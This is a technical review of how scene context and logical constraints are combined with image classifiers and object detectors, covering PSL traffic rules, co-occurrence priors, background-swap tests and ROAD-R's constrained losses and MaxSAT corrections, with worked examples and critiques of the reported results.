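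Accuracy is also well below the average for some groups. iNaturalist estimates that only 76% of Research Grade records of rare North American insects are correct, with a wide margin of 64% to 85% because the sample contained only 74 records. A filtered list is most likely to mislead when a rare species has common look-alikes, and few people can spot the error in those cases. A test on records identified from DNA would avoid most of the circularity, and fungus enthusiasts on iNaturalist already sequence many of their finds.

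Searching for unusual records removes some errors from the loop, but it cannot catch those that the map itself causes. If someone in Sequoia National Park accepts the suggestion of *M. orbiculatus*, the wrong record lies inside the expected range and is not flagged, while a correct record of *M. fremontii* in the same cell counts as unexpected. Finding such mistakes requires knowledge from outside the model. *iNatator*, by Zhu, Pogorelov and colleagues, presents a tool for this purpose, in which experts mark the cells where a species does or does not occur. The tool converts their markings into labelled coordinates for further training, including confirmed absences, which sightings cannot supply.

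## Judging an object by its surroundings

*Scene context*, meaning the type of place and the other objects around an object, comes from the same picture that the main model already has, unlike the location that iNaturalist combines with its image scores. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the research, notes that the background and neighbouring objects help people identify a partly hidden object. A computer can also use them to narrow its search to the places where an object is likely to be. But a network trained on ordinary photographs has probably learned many of these regularities already, so it is less obvious what an explicit scene prior can add.

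### Rules with weights

In *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, Adilova, Schulz and colleagues (2021) expressed scene knowledge as soft rules. They worked on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and asked whether rules about an object's surroundings and colours could still identify it when glare or bad weather made the network unreliable. The rules sort objects into three types (pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic signals) and, despite the title, do not mention plants.

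The rules are written in Probabilistic Soft Logic (PSL). *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) defines the language in full. A PSL program contains statements such as "object 1 stands on a pavement" and "object 1 is a pedestrian", each with a soft truth value. Some values are observed, and the program infers the others. A rule is a template with placeholders, for example "if X stands on a pavement, X is a pedestrian". PSL makes one copy of the template for every object in the image, a step called *grounding*.

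For each copy, PSL computes how far the rule is from holding. It uses the Łukasiewicz form to combine conditions joined by "and". If the conditions have the joint value c and the conclusion has the value h, the *distance to satisfaction* is max(0, c − h). A rule incurs no penalty as long as its conclusion is at least as true as its combined conditions.

Finally, PSL looks for the unknown values that make the total cost as small as possible:

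total cost = Σ weight × (distance to satisfaction)²

The values with the lowest penalty are also the most probable under the model, because probability falls exponentially as the penalty rises. A rule without a weight is a hard constraint. Adilova and colleagues used one, which requires an object's values for the three types to sum to 1.

Squaring the distance is optional in PSL, but it resolves conflicts more sensibly. Bach and colleagues give the example of two mutually exclusive answers, one with evidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. With plain distances and equal weights, every split from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6 is equally good, including splits that favour the answer with less evidence. With squared distances, only the split of 0.65 and 0.35 is optimal. Both versions of the problem are convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal.

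### One object, three rules

Adilova and colleagues wrote 20 weighted rules by hand and then fitted the weights to annotated training images. Three of them are:

| Rule | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| If an object stands on a pavement, it is a pedestrian | 0.957 |
| If an object has yellow in it, it is a traffic sign | 0.561 |
| If an object is close to a traffic sign, it is a pedestrian | 0.00014 |

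Suppose that an object stands on a pavement with a truth value of 0.8 and has yellow in it with a value of 0.5. These values are invented, but the weights are real. The pavement rule then adds no penalty only if "pedestrian" is at least 0.8, and the yellow rule only if "traffic sign" is at least 0.5. Since the values for the types must sum to 1, these two must fall short by a total of 0.3. The total penalty is smallest when the shortfall is divided in inverse proportion to the weights, so "pedestrian" falls short by 0.11 and "traffic sign" by 0.19. The result is 0.69 for pedestrian, 0.31 for traffic sign and 0 for traffic signal.

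Now suppose the object is also close to a second object, the second object is a traffic sign, and both statements have a value of 0.9. Their joint value is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so under the nearby-sign rule "pedestrian" should also be at least 0.8. This rule's weight is so small that it changes the result only in the fifth decimal place. If it had the same weight as the pavement rule, it would raise "pedestrian" to 0.73.

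The researchers regard such tiny weights as a way to find bad rules. In their introduction, they give the example that something on a zebra crossing and close to a traffic sign is very likely a person. In the training data, however, being close to a sign evidently did not help to tell people from signs and signals. A rule that an object with buildings or vegetation behind it is a pedestrian had an even lower weight, 0.00003, presumably because signs and signals have the same things behind them.

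The weights only measure a rule's importance relative to the others, not its probability of being true. The Lamarr Institute's *Plants don’t walk on the street*, a summary of the work by Adilova, describes them as how likely the rules are to be true. Its example is the rule that an object on a pedestrian path and near traffic lights is a pedestrian. This rule has a weight of 0.246, about a quarter of that of the pavement rule, which applies to the same objects and more. Being near traffic lights hardly makes someone on a pavement less likely to be a person, so the weight is probably low because the pavement rule already provided most of the evidence that these objects are pedestrians.

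None of the 20 rules has "traffic signal" as its conclusion. An object can be classified as one only by elimination, when the values the rules assign to the other two types add up to less than 1.

### Testing the rules in bad weather

The researchers trained their main model, a small segmentation network called ERFNet, on A2D2, a set of driving scenes recorded by Audi. They merged the original labels into 13 classes, one of which covered both signs and signals. The network reached an average IoU of 0.59, with 0.63 for signs and signals and only 0.26 for pedestrians.

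They then added artificial brightness, fog, frost or snow to the test images, each at five levels of severity. The network's score for an object was the share of its pixels the network classified correctly, and the rules' score was the truth value they gave to the correct type. In a third condition, the researchers fed the network's scores into PSL as prior assumptions about each object's type. This reverses the usual roles, because the network supplies the prior and the background knowledge modifies it.

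At the highest brightness, the network's scores dropped sharply while the rules' scores barely changed. For traffic signals under increasing frost, the rules' average score declined only slightly, and the network and rules combined kept scoring higher than the network alone.

The comparison favoured the rules, as Adilova and colleagues largely acknowledge. They took the objects' outlines from the ground truth, so the corruption did not affect them. The rules were therefore used only to assign each already outlined object to one of three classes, while the network had to choose among 13 classes for every pixel. The depth maps used to judge which objects are close together also seem to have come from the clean images. Only the colours and the network's labels for the ground and background came from the corrupted ones. A network can probably still recognise large areas such as roads and pavements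 in conditions where it misses a distant sign.

The pedestrian result matters most for safety but has the weakest evidence. The test set contained only about 20 pedestrians, compared with about 2,000 traffic signs. The network failed to recognise most of the pedestrians, so the fact that the rules did better doesn't show that they would outperform a good pedestrian detector.

Some of the apparent robustness also came from the corruption itself. Brightness and snow add white to an image, and under one rule, an object containing white and blue is a traffic sign. Suppose a sign has a value of 0.6 for blue and 0.5 for white, which gives the two conditions a joint value of 0.1. If snow raises white to 0.9 and blue stays the same, the joint value rises to 0.5, so the rule supports "traffic sign" much more strongly even though the image is worse. Adilova and colleagues saw the sign rules' confidence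 rise in this way. This looks like robustness when the object is a sign, but snow could also strengthen the rule's support for "traffic sign" when the object is a pedestrian in a blue coat.

The study shows that hand-written rules about surroundings can still provide information about an object when a network fails to identify it correctly. It leaves open whether the rules would still help if the system had to find the objects itself. The researchers suggest getting the outlines from additional sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but those would not be fully reliable either.

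### Counting which objects occur where

A simpler method replaces the rules with a table of counts. King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, wanted to improve the recognition of objects that are partly hidden behind others. Their Scene-Context Update uses YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018, to draw boxes and score the possible labels for each. A second network classifies the scene, and the method then picks

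final label = the object o with the highest P(o | box) × P(o | scene)

P(o | box) is the detector's score. P(o | scene) is an *object-scene co-occurrence statistic*, the share of labelled objects in that type of scene that are type o.

The main data set covers ten grocery items in a single home, with 250 photographs of items on their own and 500 of items in natural, cluttered settings. In the refrigerator, 12.8% of the objects were Diet Coke and none were canned tomato soup. If the detector scores a half-hidden can there at 0.5 for tomato soup and 0.4 for Diet Coke, multiplying the scores by these shares gives 0 and 0.051, so the label changes to Diet Coke. On the kitchen counter, where 12.3% of the objects were tomato soup and 8.4% were Diet Coke, the same can would still be labeled tomato soup.

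Because the table has a zero for cans of tomato soup in the refrigerator, the system can never recognise one that somebody has put there. The counts describe the habits of one household, or of the people who arranged its groceries for the camera. A small minimum value in every cell would avoid the problem.

King and colleagues report the following totals, which are the same for precision and recall:

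| Test | YOLOv3 alone | With Scene-Context Update |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries, trained on cluttered photographs | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Groceries, trained on isolated items | 51.1% | 57.4% |
| Groceries, trained on both | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Litter outdoors | 29.7% | 28.6% |

The smallest differences mean very little. One more correct answer in a test of 138 objects would raise the score from 70.3% to 71.0%, and the fall on litter matches a change from 27 to 26 correct out of 91.

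The larger gain, 6.3 points, came when the detector had learned from items photographed on their own. That detector could not have learned which items belong in a refrigerator, so the table gave it new information. The comparison may be partly unfair, though. Photographs of isolated items cannot show how often each item occurs in each scene, so the counts presumably came from the cluttered photographs, which the detector without the table did not get to use. Some results also got worse despite the overall gain. For canned chowder, recall rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, but precision fell from 45.7% to 36.9% because the method applied that label to more objects that were not chowder.

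The method also changed the kind of mistakes made. With the update, the remaining errors were mostly confusions between items that belong in the same scene, while the detector alone was more likely to choose an item from elsewhere. This is to be expected, because a prior based only on the scene can rule out soymilk in the cupboard but is almost no help in telling two packets of rice apart.

On litter, part of the problem is the formula, which favours common objects because it omits the division by the overall base rate P(o) that the full rule for combining an image with a prior requires. The data come from TACO, a collection of outdoor photographs in which the mix of litter is similar across scenes. Plastic bags make up 25–32% of the objects on pavement, vegetation and sand, and styrofoam 3–5%. Suppose that the detector gives an object on sand 0.7 for styrofoam and 0.2 for plastic bag. The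 update multiplies these scores by the objects' shares on sand, 0.049 and 0.297, which gives 0.034 and 0.059. The label therefore changes to plastic bag, even though styrofoam is slightly more common on sand than elsewhere. With the division, using the average over the three scenes as the base rate, the scores are about 0.88 and 0.21, and the label remains styrofoam.

King and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each type of scene and used the scene classifier to choose between them. This scored 85.5% on the cluttered groceries and 37.9% on litter, far more than the table of counts did. The percentages for individual items imply that the researchers scored the methods on different numbers of objects, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a network can make better use of the scene than a table can, if there are enough training images for every scene.

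### How much room is left for context

Earlier work had found that context adds little to a well-trained detector. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (Barnea and Ben-Shahar, 2017) collected results from 12 papers that had added context to a detector. On PASCAL, a standard set of photographs, most of the methods gained less than two points of average precision for most types of object, and some made the results worse.

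They then calculated how much a detector could gain from perfect knowledge of which other objects are in an image and where, combined with the detector's scores in the best way they could find. For Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector of the time, the limit was 5.5 points for suitcases and 4.7 for hot dogs, but only 1.6 for cats and 1.5 for zebras. For another detector on KITTI, a set of road scenes, the limit was 1.8 points for pedestrians, 1.6 for cyclists and 0.7 for cars. A real system would gain less, because it has to recognise the other objects first.

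Badly placed boxes were the main obstacle to improving detection with context. A detector can use context to infer that a supposed ball in a treetop is probably foliage. But a box that covers only half of a real car has the same surroundings as a box that fits it exactly, so a method that raises scores in favourable surroundings raises both scores. When Barnea and Ben-Shahar required a closer fit (an IoU of 0.75 instead of 0.5), most of the possible gain disappeared.

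Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar (2019), in *Seeing without Looking*, reached a similar result by building such a system. Their network received a detector's list of labels, positions and confidence scores, without the image, and assigned new scores. It learned to lower the confidence of out-of-place objects and duplicate boxes, which improved several strong detectors by 0.5 to 1 point. Perfect scores for the same boxes would have improved the detectors by up to about 15 points, so using the surroundings achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

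One explanation is that the detectors were already using the context. They learn from whole photographs, and Barnea and Ben-Shahar point out that a detector's deeper neurons can respond to the entire image. If this is right, a detector should do worse when the surroundings are misleading.

### Moving objects to the wrong background

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested this by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. To measure how well an object fits a type of scene, they used *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

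NPMI(o, s) = log₂ [ P(o, s) / (P(o) × P(s)) ] / −log₂ P(o, s)

P(o) is the share of images that contain the object, P(s) the share that show the scene, and P(o, s) the share with both. Suppose an object appears in 10% of images and a scene in 1%. If they were unrelated, 0.1% of images would have both, and the score would be 0. If 0.5% have both, the score is log₂ 5 / −log₂ 0.005, or about 0.30. If only 0.02% do, it is about −0.19. The scale runs from −1 for things that never occur together to 1 for things that always do.

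The researchers estimated these scores from about 1.8 million photographs of 365 types of place, using a detector called YOLO-World to find 80 types of object. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a zen garden. The scores correlate reasonably well with those computed from the five detectors under test (0.68 to 0.78). But YOLO-World is itself a detector and may overlook objects in unusual places. If it does, the table understates how often they occur there.

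For the main test, they took 1,079 single-object photographs from COCO, a standard detection data set, and pasted each object onto 30 backgrounds that ranged from very unsuitable to very suitable. They excluded backgrounds in which a detector had found other objects. To make the result look less like a collage, they trimmed and softened the object's edge, adjusted its brightness by up to 15% to match the new background, and blurred it slightly.

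All five detectors missed far more objects than on the original photographs:

| Detector | Missed objects | False alarms | Average precision (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | 0.81 |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | 0.87 |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | 0.89 |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | 0.78 |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | 0.93 |

Average precision understates this effect. Faster R-CNN missed more than three times as many objects as before, yet its average precision fell by only 11%. The number of false alarms also fell, so the detectors were more often failing to report objects than mistaking them for something else.

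Zlotnikov and colleagues then checked whether the detectors had produced a low-confidence box that the usual threshold removed. In a related test on the full COCO validation set, they counted the objects for which a detector proposed any roughly correct box, even at 1% confidence. On the least suitable fifth of backgrounds, this number fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. In most of these cases, no box remained whose score a prior could have raised.

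Some of the extra misses come from the pasting itself rather than the meaning of the scene. As a control, the researchers sorted backgrounds by how similar the spelling of the object's name was to that of the scene, which amounts to choosing backgrounds at random. The detectors still missed 40–126% more objects. Averaged over the five detectors, this is about half of the increase in the main test, although that average gives more weight to the extreme backgrounds. The pattern held, however, across five levels of blending, from a crude cut-out to heavy smoothing. In another test, single-colour backgrounds raised the number of missed objects by 13% on average, and for every detector the increase was smaller than with natural substitutes. This suggests that the wrong surroundings are worse than none, though the two figures are not strictly comparable, since one covers all the objects in an image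 and the other only a selected one.

Surprisingly, the detectors did best on backgrounds with a score near 0, where object and scene occur together about as often as chance would predict, rather than on the most suitable backgrounds. On the most suitable fifth, 9.9% fewer objects had a usable box than in the original photographs, compared with 3.6% fewer on the middle fifth. The researchers suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of features for objects in familiar scenes, such as size, lighting and position, and that pasted objects fall outside this range.

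They found the same shape in unaltered COCO photographs, which rules out pasting as the only cause. Compared with the middle fifth, average precision was 23–35% lower for the objects that fitted their scenes worst and 6–14% lower for those that fitted best. But these groups contain different objects. A shelf of books in a library, for example, fits its scene well but is hard to separate into individual books, so the drop for the best-fitting objects may have little to do with context. The pasted images avoid this problem because every object appears on the whole range of backgrounds, but they have their own artefacts. The loss on unsuitable backgrounds is the more reliable finding because it is larger and appears in both tests.

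### Adding a prior to a detector that already has one

If a detector has learned to use the scene during training, its output is no longer evidence independent of the scene. Suppose that pedestrians and signs are equally common overall, that an object's own appearance favours "pedestrian" by 9 to 1, and that the scene favours "sign" by 9 to 1. The two cancel out, so the correct probability of a pedestrian is 50%. A detector that weighs the scene correctly already reports this. Multiplying by the scene prior counts the scene twice and lowers the probability to 10%. This error most affects pedestrians in unusual places, whom the detector is already most likely to miss.

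The PSL system is vulnerable to the same error. Adilova and colleagues fitted the rule weights to ground-truth labels without the network's predictions, so the weights reflect how informative a pavement is on its own, not how much it adds to a network that may already have used it. Fitting the weights together with the network's scores would let a redundant rule's weight shrink, as the nearby-sign rule's did. The data would have to include objects in unusual places, because otherwise a rule that suppresses them would appear harmless.

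Another option is to make the detector less dependent on the scene. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M with about 11,000 additional images in which they had swapped the background. On ordinary photographs, it missed 18% fewer objects than a version trained without them. But shrinking or rotating objects in the additional images helped about as much, so the benefit may have come from variety in general. On swapped backgrounds the improvement was small, from 0.35 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 means no loss. In *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) penalise a detector during training if its internal description of an object changes with the background. They report that its accuracy stays about the same when the background changes, while that of comparable detectors falls.

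A detector of that kind would work better with an explicit scene prior, because the two would share less evidence. Another option would be to leave the detector's score unchanged and use the scene only to flag odd detections for a second look. Neither approach recovers an object if the detector has not drawn a box around it. Finding those objects requires a source that does not depend on the same image, such as the lidar that Adilova and colleagues propose.

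## Logical requirements on road-event detection

Adilova and colleagues gave their scene rules weights because a pavement makes a pedestrian likely but not certain. Other facts about the road seem to have no exceptions, so hard constraints are the natural choice for them. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) presented *ROAD-R*, the first public driving data set with such constraints written in logic. It extends ROAD, which consists of 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a vehicle in Oxford. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and gave each box labels from a set of 41: 10 for the type of agent (such as a pedestrian, a bus or a traffic light), 19 for what it is doing and 12 for where it is. The colour of a traffic light counts as something it is doing.

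A detector gives every box a score between 0 and 1 for each label, and the labels that score above a chosen threshold form its prediction for that box. With 41 labels, there are 2⁴¹ possible predictions, or about 2.2 trillion. The 243 rules of ROAD-R allow only 4,985,868 of them, about one in 440,000.

### Writing and filtering the rules

Every rule is a list of statements joined by "or", at least one of which must be true. The rule about traffic lights is "not red or not green". Of the 243 rules, 214 are like this one and forbid two labels from applying together. Another 27 link agents to actions. For example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and a car must be doing at least one thing that cars do, such as overtaking or stopping. The remaining two require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

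Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote a first set of rules by hand and removed those that followed from other rules. They then removed every rule that at least one ground-truth label in the data violated.

The researchers left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because it is a norm that pedestrians do not always follow. As a hard constraint, it would force the system to replace a correct description of a jaywalker with a false one. An assumption of this kind played a part in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018. The researchers mention that a richer logic could express such norms, but they preferred to keep the first version simple.

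The filter also removed the true rule that nothing can move towards the vehicle and away from it at the same time, because some boxes in ROAD carry both labels by mistake. Keeping the rule would have contradicted the labels used for training and scoring. Without it, a detector can report that a car is both approaching and receding and still count as fully compliant. Correcting the labels would have been better, and Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that rules can help to prevent annotation errors.

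The filter can also fail in the opposite direction, because a false rule survives if no label contradicts it. Under one of the 243 rules, a traffic light cannot be red and amber at once. But the videos come from Oxford, and British traffic lights show both colours together just before they turn green. Under another rule, a cyclist cannot brake. The definition of the "brake" label mentions lit brake lights, which may be why no cyclist in the data has it. Such rules reflect the annotators' conventions more than what happens on the road. Enforcing them does no harm in a test against the same annotators' labels, but it would make a car discard correct observations.

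### How often the detectors broke the rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors without the rules. All six use the basic 3D-RetinaNet design but differ in how they combine information from successive frames. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of their predictions broke at least one rule, and the share reached 99% at 0.9. All six sometimes reported a light as red and green at once.

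The RCGRU detector was more accurate than the C2D detector but broke more rules. Its frame-level mean average precision (mAP), calculated on single video frames, was higher whether a box needed an IoU of 0.5 or 0.75 to count as correct.

The 90% figure probably makes contradictory predictions seem more common than they were. If no label for a box reaches the threshold, the empty prediction contains no contradiction but still breaks the two rules that require an agent and a location. The average prediction in the experiment also broke about two rules, and violations became more common as the threshold rose. Both results would be expected if most violations came from boxes with missing labels, in which case contradictions such as a traffic light labelled both red and green would be a small part of the total. The rate also depends on the set-up. In experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, an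 unconstrained network satisfied the rules of ROAD-R in 65% of its predictions.

### A penalty during training

One remedy is a *constrained loss*, which adds a penalty for broken rules to the detector's usual training loss:

penalty = α × Σ (1 − t(r)) over all rules r

Here t(r) is the soft truth value of rule r, and α sets the weight of the rules in the loss. The earlier table of t-norms used a traffic light with red at 0.8 and green at 0.6. With α at 10, the rule that a light cannot be both red and green adds 4.0 to the loss for this example in the Łukasiewicz form, 6.0 in the Gödel form and 4.8 in the product form. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried all three forms with α at 1, 10 and 100, and 100 never gave the best results.

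The Łukasiewicz form worked best at an IoU of 0.5. It raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points for four of the six detectors, left it unchanged for one and lowered it by 0.3 for the other. The choice of form mattered a great deal, as RCGRU gained 1.0 point with the Łukasiewicz form but lost 1.2 with the Gödel form.

However, the penalty hardly reduced the number of inadmissible predictions. One likely reason is that it sums the rules' truth values, while a prediction is admissible only if it satisfies every rule. An empty prediction is inadmissible, but it satisfies 241 of the 243 rules and so reaches 99.2% of the maximum sum.

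The penalty may also conflict with the ordinary labels. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2023) describes an implementation that applies it to all of the roughly 67,000 candidate boxes the detector considers in each frame. Most contain only background. The ordinary loss trains the detector to give these boxes no labels, while the two rules about agents and locations push it to label them. Both rules hold for the boxes that annotators drew, but not for background.

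### Correcting the output with a MaxSAT solver

The other remedy is a *constrained output*, which leaves the detector unchanged and replaces each inadmissible prediction with an admissible one. There are usually many admissible candidates, and Giunchiglia and colleagues treat the choice among them as a *MaxSAT* problem. A MaxSAT solver receives some statements that must hold and others that it may violate for a penalty, and it finds the solution with the lowest total penalty. Here the 243 rules must hold, while the solver may violate any of 41 statements, one per label, that the label stays as the detector predicted it. The problem is hard in general, but the solver needed only about a millisecond for these rules.

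The result depends on the penalty for changing each label. The simplest policy sets every penalty to 1, so the solver makes as few changes as possible. A second policy uses the label's average precision, which measures how well the detector recognises that label. A third multiplies the average precision by the detector's confidence in its current prediction. This confidence is the label's score if the score is above the threshold, and 1 minus the score if it is below.

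Take a box that scores 0.9 for "traffic light", 0.8 for "red" and 0.6 for "green", with a threshold of 0.5. The prediction contains all three labels and breaks one rule. Suppose that the detector's average precision is 0.5 for red lights and 0.3 for green ones (these numbers are invented). The options are:

| Correction | Cost if every flip costs 1 | Cost weighted by precision and confidence |
|---|---|---|
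| Remove "green" | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Remove "red" | 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Remove both | 2 | 0.58 |

If the solver only counts flips, the possible corrections tie, and it may delete the label with more evidence. The weighted policy removes "green" by lowering its score from 0.6 to 0.499, below the threshold, which leaves the box labelled as a red light.

If the two precisions were swapped, the penalty would be 0.24 for removing "red" and 0.30 for removing "green", and the system would report a green light although red fit the image better. The policy treats this mistake and its opposite as equally bad, although driving through a red light can kill somebody and stopping at a green one is a nuisance. The solver accepts any positive weights, so a designer could set a high penalty for deleting "red", but Giunchiglia and colleagues tested only weights based on the detector's performance.

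The table below shows the accuracy of the six detectors at an IoU of 0.5. The last column gives the results for the Łukasiewicz loss combined with the weighted correction.

| Detector | No rules | Łukasiewicz loss | Fewest flips | Weighted flips | Loss and weighted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
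| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

Flipping the fewest labels lowered accuracy for every detector, at IoU thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.75. The rules may be one reason. Suppose a detector gives a box a score of 0.45 for each of "car", "moving away" and the lane ahead, and almost nothing for any other label. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction is empty and has to be corrected. Making it a car takes three flips, because the rules require a car to have an action and a location, but making it a traffic light takes only one, because a traffic light needs neither. The smallest correction therefore changes a probable car into a traffic light, which the rules allow but a person would reject at once.

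Weighting the flips doesn't rule this out. If every label has an average precision of 0.5, the three flips have a total weight of 3 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.83, and the single flip has a weight of about 0.5. But the weighting favours changing labels that the detector recognises badly, and these have little accuracy to lose. This probably helps explain why the weighted policy never lowered the score.

### What one point and full compliance are worth

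The best model was RCGRU with both remedies. Its accuracy rose from 30.78 to 31.81 at an IoU of 0.5 and from 15.98 to 17.27 at 0.75. None of its predictions broke a rule, whereas at least 92% of predictions did when the rules were not used.

The loss alone reached 31.78 and 17.26, which was nearly all of the accuracy gain, but compliance came entirely from the correction. When Giunchiglia and colleagues applied only the weighted correction to RCGRU, they had to change more than nine in ten predictions, yet accuracy at an IoU of 0.5 stayed at 30.78. Making the predictions consistent therefore did not make them more correct on balance. Many of the corrected boxes presumably scored too low to affect the measure much.

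A gain of one point also closes only about 1.5% of the gap between the original detector and a perfect score, at both IoU thresholds. It may be slightly inflated, because the published figures are the best over several values of α and several thresholds, and the detectors without rules did not have these options. When the same group later repeated the training with RCGRU, the Łukasiewicz loss again raised the score, by 1.03 points, and the Gödel form again lowered it, by 1.23, which suggests that the effect is not pure chance. But the detector without rules scored 33.57 in that experiment with three-quarters of the labelled data and 33.39 with all of it, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

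Full compliance is more valuable to the software that uses the detections. A planning program that never receives a traffic light labelled both red and green does not need a special case for one, and engineers can state this property without testing every possible video. But high scores for both colours are a warning that the detector has failed to tell them apart, and correction hides this warning by giving the planner an ordinary red or green label. Passing on the corrected label with a note that it was corrected would be safer.

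The rules also miss the most important mistakes. Each rule applies to one box in one frame, so a traffic light labelled red, then green, then red again in three consecutive frames breaks none of them. The rules can't catch a missed pedestrian either, because there is no box to check.

Moving a detector to a new city lowers its scores by far more than the rules can recover. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) applied the same labelling scheme to videos from Phoenix, San Francisco and other American places. It tested a detector trained in Oxford on these videos, and the scores for recognising agents fell by 78% on both measures. It reports that a constrained loss improved performance on the new data but made training about 2.75 times slower. Most of the rules should transfer well, since a car cannot also be a pedestrian in any city. The ban on red with amber should work even better on the American videos,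 because American lights do not normally show the two together.

### Training with fewer labels

The constrained loss was at first hard to run at this scale because the obvious implementation builds a three-dimensional table with an entry for every combination of candidate box, rule and label. Stoian and colleagues give the example of 55,000 boxes per frame, ten frames, 200 rules and 50 labels, which produces 5.5 billion entries and takes about 20 GiB. Training requires five such tables, or 100 GiB, which is more than the largest graphics processor of the time could hold.

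Most of the entries are zero, because the longest rule mentions only 15 of the 41 labels. Stoian and colleagues therefore keep only a two-dimensional table of boxes and rules and fill it one label at a time. Suppose that a box scores 0.4 for "car", 0.9 for "moving" and 0.9 for "stopped", and that the rules are "not moving or car" and "not moving or not stopped". In the Gödel form, the value of an "or" is that of its truest part. Both rules start at 0, and the calculation goes as follows:

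1. "Car" raises the first rule to 0.4.
2. "Not moving" has a value of 0.1, which leaves the first rule at 0.4 and raises the second to 0.1.
3. "Not stopped" also has a value of 0.1, so the second rule stays there.

The result is the same as with the large table, but all 243 rules now fit in less than 25 GiB. The standard method could handle at most 40 rules on the same processor.

This made it practical to test whether rules can replace some of the labelled data:

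| Share of labels used | No rules | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

With a fifth of the labels, the Gödel form added almost four points and brought the detector close to its score with half the labels and no rules. This is a much stronger case for the constrained loss than the one-point gain on the full data. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that writing 243 rules takes little time compared with labelling hours of video frame by frame.

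Stoian and colleagues also applied the penalty to unlabelled video, adding an equal amount of it to the 10% of labelled data. At first this clearly helped only the product form and made the Łukasiewicz form worse. When they first trained the detector on labels alone before switching on the rules, all three forms improved, and the product form reached 27.24, which is 2.75 points above the detector without rules. Early in training, a detector's scores are close to guesses, so making them consistent with each other teaches it little about what is in the picture.

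### Guarantees built into the network

A MaxSAT solver corrects the detector's output after training, so the detector never learns to account for the correction. *CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues) instead builds compliance with the rules into the network. An earlier version of its layer required every rule to have at least one positive label, so it could not handle the many rules in ROAD-R that only forbid a pair of labels. *PiShield* (2024) packages such layers for the PyTorch library. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* notes that a layer of this kind guarantees that the rules hold for any input.

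Guaranteed compliance does not ensure a good correction. Suppose a detector scores "red" at 0.8 and "green" at 0.6, and a simple layer adjusts one label at a time so that the two scores sum to no more than 1. If the layer handles red first, it keeps red at 0.8 and lowers green to 0.2, which gives a red light. If it handles green first, it keeps green at 0.6 and lowers red to 0.4, which gives a green light. Both results comply, but the second contradicts the stronger evidence.

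Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, suspect that local corrections of this kind explain why CCN+ did poorly in their tests. They generated artificial tasks with randomly chosen rules and compared a standard network that ignores the rules with three methods: CCN+, an exact solver that flips the fewest labels, and a *sequential model*. The sequential model did not receive the rules, but it predicts the labels one after another and takes the earlier ones into account.

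| Rules per label | CCN+ | Exact solver | Sequential model | Violations, standard network | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.02 | +3.86 | +7.48 | 10.46% | 1.12% |
| 3 | +0.02 | +2.90 | +6.16 | 8.68% | 0.44% |
| 4 | −1.58 | +1.60 | +3.14 | 4.04% | 0.00% |

The first three columns of results show the change in accuracy in percentage points. The figures for CCN+ are close to the margin of error, but the other two methods clearly improved accuracy. All the gains from rules shrank with more data, as they had on ROAD-R. The exact solver added 6.1 points with 400 training examples and 1.7 with 16,000.

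Flipping the fewest labels always helped here but always hurt on ROAD-R, at least partly because the scoring differs. Buleshnyi and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if every label is right. An inadmissible prediction is therefore already wrong, and correcting it can't lower the score. ROAD-R scores each label separately, so a correction that deletes a right label or adds a wrong one lowers the score. The synthetic data may also favour the solver, because one of the two methods used to generate correct answers applies the same minimal correction to a network's output.

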